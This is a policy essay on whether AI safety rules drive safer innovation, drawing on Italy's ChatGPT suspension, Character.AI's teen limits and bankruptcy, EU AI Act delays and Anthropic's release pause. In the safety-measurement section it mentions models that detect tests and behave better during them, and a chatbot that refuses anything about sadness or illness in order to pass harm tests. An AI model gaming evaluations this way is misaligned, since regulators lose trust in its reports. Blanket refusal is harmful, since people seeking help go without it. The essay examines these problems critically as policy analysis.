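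Where the table's first column is "yes", alternatives already exist, so a ban would mostly lead companies to adopt them. New invention would come from making those alternatives earn more, for example with AI that matches ads to a page's content without knowing who is reading it. Investors would have a clear reason to fund that work only if they expected the ban to last and to cover large platforms' own data.

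Many supporters of bans on face databases and emotion recognition want the use to end, so the lack of a substitute is not an argument against a ban. But a government needs stronger evidence of harm to ban these businesses than to ban behavioural ads. With no replacement, it gives up whatever good they did, such as helping police solve crimes by searching for a face. In the two-product example, the harm had to exceed 60 instead of 40 when the firm had nothing else worth building.

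## Would limits on unsafe AI products lead to safer ones?

A company that sells searches of strangers' faces has no lawful version of its product to fall back on, but the maker of a chatbot that has harmed a teenager may be able to build a version that doesn't cause such harm. Governments restrict unsafe AI products in three main ways. A user ban keeps a product away from certain people, usually children. A release condition lets a firm sell a product only after the product meets safety requirements, as the FDA does with new drugs. High-risk duties let firms use AI for sensitive decisions such as hiring, but require them to manage the risks.

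Release conditions, bans and high-risk duties give firms different incentives to make products safer. Suppose a firm could make its chatbot safe for teenagers at a cost of 20 and then earn 50 from them. Under a release condition, the firm would gain 30 by doing so. If all chatbots for teenagers were banned, it would lose the 20, because it couldn't sell them even a safe version. High-risk duties reward safety only up to the required level.

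The rules are too recent for patent studies like those on cars and CFCs, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The authority mainly objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The authority also objected that OpenAI did not tell people what it collected and did nothing to keep young children from using ChatGPT.

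In April the authority set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, name a proper legal basis for training, and ask users their age. It also had to let people correct or delete false information about themselves and object to their data being used in training, even if they had never used ChatGPT.

Service resumed on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published fuller notices, put up a form for Europeans who wanted to keep their data out of training, and added a button for Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent. It said it could not yet correct false statements about people and offered to delete the information instead.

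OpenAI could make these changes in four weeks because they required no invention. The model stayed the same, and a 12-year-old could pass the age check by pressing a button. OpenAI also had reason to settle quickly, because European regulators had formed a joint task force on ChatGPT in mid-April and other countries might have followed Italy. The suspension led OpenAI to adopt existing safeguards, but it is weak evidence of whether a longer or stricter rule would have produced better ones.

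Three studies used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers depended on it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared users of GitHub, where programmers store and publish code, in Italy and in other European countries. The two groups released finished software at very similar rates on the working days before the ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose, as did use of the anonymous browser Tor. Programmers seem to have released less software for two days while they worked out how to get around the ban.

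*Beyond Code* (2025) estimated a much smaller immediate fall in productivity, 8.7 per cent. That may be too low, because it averages programmers who lost ChatGPT with those who kept it through a VPN. If a quarter of them had kept it, the fall among the rest would have been about 12 per cent. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* found that experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code. It also notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

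The direction of the average effect is believable, but its size depends heavily on what the researchers counted as output. All three studies measure what users lost during the interruption, not whether OpenAI or its competitors changed their research, and four weeks would have been too short to see such a change.

### Companion chatbots and teenagers

A companion chatbot plays a character and talks to the user as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Character.AI was one of the best-known companies offering them. In 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself after months of conversation with one of its characters. His family sued, and other families later did too.

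On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). Under-18s made up about 10 per cent of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The company cited questions from regulators, and the day before the announcement Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Character.AI acted under the threat of a ban, much as SC Johnson dropped CFCs from its spray cans before the law required it.

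As a substitute, the company launched Stories, in which teenagers choose the characters and decide how an illustrated plot develops. Teenagers also kept access to some of the app's other features, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Unlike the Chinese tutors who moved into online retail, the company put some of its effort into a different product for the same customers. But interactive fiction is decades old, and it doesn't give teenagers somebody to talk to, which is what many of them had come for. It is unclear how many stayed and how many went to another chatbot.

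It is also unclear how safe the substitute is. Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company, complained that the change was "not a complete ban" and that minors could still use other features the state considers harmful. Stories was one of the features still open to them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts that the company could identify minors. A company can ask for a birth date, which is easy to fake, or for identity documents, which means collecting sensitive data from adults as well as minors.

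State laws have mostly stopped short of bans. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer the user to crisis services, and remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and lets people harmed by a violation sue. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content.

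These are design standards, and a company can meet most of them with a few weeks of programming. A stricter Californian bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that it might in effect ban minors from using such products altogether. His concern was reasonable, since almost any chatbot could say something harmful once in a million conversations. But unlike the enacted laws, the bill would have let a company keep its young customers if it built a safe enough chatbot. If the bill had set a maximum rate of harmful responses instead of requiring that a chatbot not be foreseeably capable of harm, it would have been much more like the limits on car exhaust.

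### Did the restriction bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it ended open-ended chat for teenagers. Its accounts suggest that something other than safety rules caused the bankruptcy, although the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

Character.AI had always lost money. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. These figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, which the technology news site 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarised. In August 2026 the company was still losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

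If teenagers had brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, restricting them would have reduced the company's revenue by at most about $0.5 million a month, roughly 6 per cent of its monthly loss. Teenagers may have used the service more than adults and seen more advertisements, but even three times that sum would leave most of the loss unexplained. The restriction may also have saved money. In the first eight months of 2026 the company spent about $7 million a month on computing, more than it ever earned in a month, so the average user probably cost more than they brought in.

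Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company named legal costs as a cause of its bankruptcy but acknowledged that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The early lawsuits were about harm from before the company restricted teenagers' use, so these costs came from an unsafe product rather than from a safety rule. A stronger company could have paid them and might still have had the money to build something safer.

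In the auction that followed, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with some of its legal claims, for $20 million. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

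The buyer, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, is to receive the users' chat histories so that the service can continue. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 42 states tried to block the sale. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The terms announced in December exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, but the buyer will still get those of any child the company mistook for an adult, such as a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19.

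### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices and sets requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses. The high-risk ones include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Suppliers of such systems must assess and reduce risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

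Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus, and the amendment took effect on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

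The delay happened partly because nobody had written the technical standards. Under the Act, a firm is presumed to comply if it follows standards the EU has published. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

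The delay made sense because firms did not know how to meet the rules, but it weakens their incentive to prepare. Suppose a firm can make its hiring software compliant for 100 now, or for 150 in a rush just before the new deadline in 16 months. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the 150 is worth about 132 today, so a firm that is certain of the deadline pays the 100 now. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that the EU will drop the duty before then, waiting costs only 79 on average. Waiting is cheaper whenever that chance exceeds about one in four, and one postponement gives firms a reason to raise their estimate of it.

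Firms that prepared for the August 2026 deadline lost the most, because they paid early and their competitors did not, so next time they may wait too. Congress had a similar effect on car makers when it postponed the exhaust limits in the 1970s.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU's delay changes too little and only postpones the problem. Raposo is a legal scholar who considers the duties excessive. If she is right, firms have good reason to expect another revision, and their best investment may be in lobbying for it. Someone who supports the duties could agree about these incentives and ask the EU to promise that the new dates are final.

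The duties also mostly prescribe procedures. A firm that has documented its hiring software, tested it and put a person in charge of it has largely complied, and gains little from software that treats applicants more fairly than the standard requires. Hart's warning about "best available technology" rules seems to apply here.

### A developer that paused its own releases

Firms can also set release conditions for themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether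 someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

The pause gives Anthropic a commercial reason to improve its filters. Suppose a new model would earn 10 a month, and the filters will be ready in six months, or in three if the company spends an extra 15. Under the pause, the extra spending brings in three more months of sales, worth 30, whereas without the pause it would bring in nothing. A law that set conditions for release would give every developer it covered the same incentive.

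However, Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and it can end the pause at any time. Google's promise to remove third-party cookies was also voluntary, and Google abandoned it after three postponements. Competitors can meanwhile sell to the customers Anthropic keeps waiting, so the pause costs Anthropic more the longer it lasts. The manufacturer of phosphorus fireworks that asked for a federal ban in the 1920s had the same problem.

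*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that the pause would cost little, or that it lowered the risk of a lawsuit or a ban. One day's share price isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the rise is some evidence that safety measures don't always frighten investors.

Amodei also wants legislation, which would bind competitors too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five proposed principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees.

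### Can a regulator measure safety?

The car limits worked because a regulator could put a car on a test stand and measure grams per mile. A car emits its pollutants on every trip, so a short test shows most of what matters. AI safety has no such unit, and harmful behaviour may be rare. If a chatbot service had 20 million conversations a day and one in a million went badly wrong, it would have 20 harmful conversations a day. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million conversations without a failure, and they would have to resemble real users' conversations.

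Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in general. Leading models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model could behave better during the test, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Or a developer could make a chatbot refuse anything to do with sadness or illness. That chatbot would score well on a test for harmful answers but be useless to a teenager who wanted help.

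Developers who choose and pay the evaluators that test their models may pick the most lenient ones, a practice known as "evaluator shopping". According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed that developers hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates and assigns evaluators, and that the government have the power to block risky models.

Customer demand alone can't make AI products safer, because when buyers can't recognise a safer product, a firm can't charge more for it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) notes that buyers cannot easily predict how often an AI product will make things up, and that some companies exaggerate what their products do. In the paper's model of AI suppliers, policies that make firms compete on quality always leave consumers better off but lower the profits of firms that build products on other companies'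 AI models. The model covers competition policy rather than safety rules, but it suggests that a credible public test could create demand for safety and that many of the firms affected would resist it.

Some harms are much easier to measure than safety in general. If a companion chatbot mishandles one in 50 conversations with users who say they are 14 and want to hurt themselves, 150 such test conversations would very probably reveal the problem. Testers could use ordinary accounts and give the company no warning. These tests would be equivalent to the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen, but would cost less because testers need only an internet connection. A regulator can also keep changing the questions so that the company cannot train the chatbot for them.

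### Downloadable models as a way out

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The best of these open-weight models are now Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies of all sizes were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

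Companies are switching to save money, so the report doesn't show that safety rules drive customers abroad. It does show that switching is easy, so more customers could leave if American rules make American models more expensive or more restrictive. The Montreal Protocol prevented this kind of switching for CFCs by banning imports from countries outside the treaty. A government can hardly stop people from copying a model's weights, and someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards by training the model further.

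Much depends on whom the rule covers. A release condition for developers would not affect a foreign model that anyone can already download, but a rule about products would still cover an American company that uses the model. Character.AI, for example, cut costs by replacing its own models with adapted open-weight ones, and its duties towards teenagers in California stayed the same. The EU's high-risk duties similarly apply to hiring software sold in Europe, regardless of who trained the model inside it.

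Rules on products can't reach people who run open-weight models at home. The effort and the cost of a good computer will probably limit how many teenagers do this to get an AI companion. But a single person who gets help with a weapon may be able to do great harm, so a rule that stops 99 per cent of such people doesn't help much.

### Harm before the substitute arrives

Car makers had nearly four years before the first deadline in the 1970 law, and people breathed dirty air in the meantime. CFC producers had more than eight years before the final ban. These delays gave companies time to invent, and governments could accept the harm because each extra month did limited damage.

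Harm from AI products may come quickly and fall on a few people who cannot recover from it. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers more than a year after the death of the boy in Florida. A sudden ban would have prevented further harm on its platform, but a company with four weeks to comply can only use technology that already exists.

A government can immediately ban a product for the people most at risk but exempt any version that passes a test. This stops the harm to those people while giving firms a reason to build a safer version. Requiring new products to meet conditions before release has the same effect without taking away a service people already use. Such conditions are the better choice when the possible harm is very large, because a developer can withdraw a hosted chatbot after an accident but cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded.

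Testing before release also delays products, and a delay takes up a larger share of a product's selling life in AI than in medicine. A drug can sell for a decade or more, so a three-month delay uses up perhaps 2 per cent of that time. If a frontier model earns most of its money in the 12 months before its successor appears, the same delay uses up a quarter of that period. The American drug law of 1962 is a warning about slow tests, though a safety test for a chatbot need not take as long as a clinical trial.

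### Do safety rules slow AI down?

Many politicians and companies oppose such rules because they fear that another country will win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead, and argues that this approach fails even as a national security strategy.

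Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safety rules for speed gives up something permanent for an advantage of a few months. Abiri also argues that good rules often don't slow firms down. Companies report that governance frameworks streamline their work, clear rules reduce uncertainty, and investment flows towards regulated markets. In this account, environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, the Chinese electric car maker, rather than destroying the car industry. Finally, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure because it lets adversaries and criminals get hold of the same dangerous tools.

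The argument about speed relies on research into environmental rules, including Porter and van der Linde's, but that research supports only part of it. Such rules tend to increase invention in the field they target, but seldom by enough to cover the typical firm's cost of complying. Investment did not flow towards Europe after the GDPR. Tesla earned money by selling credits to other car makers under California's electric car rule, but the rule's part in creating the electric car industry is disputed, and BYD began as a battery manufacturer and received a lot of help from the Chinese government.

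AI's rapid spread also weakens the case for rules in one respect. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, an American release condition delays a dangerous ability by only months unless other countries adopt similar conditions. Advocates of rules can answer that a few months is long enough to fix a vulnerability in widely used software, and that the same speed keeps the economic loss small.

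Safety rules may not slow AI much, particularly rules that require developers to test for specific harms before release. The evidence that they speed it up is much weaker. If compliance costs are mostly fixed, as they were under the GDPR, a rule that barely slows OpenAI could stop a start-up.

### Which rules look like the successful cases?

The four conditions from the historical cases can help compare these rules. The scores are judgements and mean the same as in the earlier tables.

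| Rule | Reachable alternative | Credible, lasting enforcement | Few places to escape to | Sets results, not methods | Actual or likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Adoption of simple safeguards; brief evasion |
| Ban on companion chatbots for minors | Partly | Partly | No | No | Other formats for some teenagers; evasion by others |
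| Required reminders and self-harm procedures (New York, California) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Adoption of the required features |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Waiting, then paperwork and compliance software |
| Limit on the rate of a specific harm, tested on the live product | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Investment in safer models and filters; some gaming of tests |
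| Independent tests before the release of frontier models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Similar, with relocation to open-weight models as the main risk |

No current AI rule closely resembles the Montreal Protocol. The closest match to the car limits would be a limit on one measurable harm, such as the share of conversations in which a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Regulators would check the live product and tighten the limit on a published schedule. Companies could start with filters, age checks and better training, which already exist in imperfect forms, as the catalytic converter did in 1970. Outside suppliers of these tools would benefit from strict limits, as Johnson Matthey did.

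Tests before release score about the same but are harder to get right. The regulator would be trying to measure the worst harms before they have happened, and it could not enforce the tests on foreign developers who publish their weights. A treaty that included China would raise that score more than any improvement in the tests.
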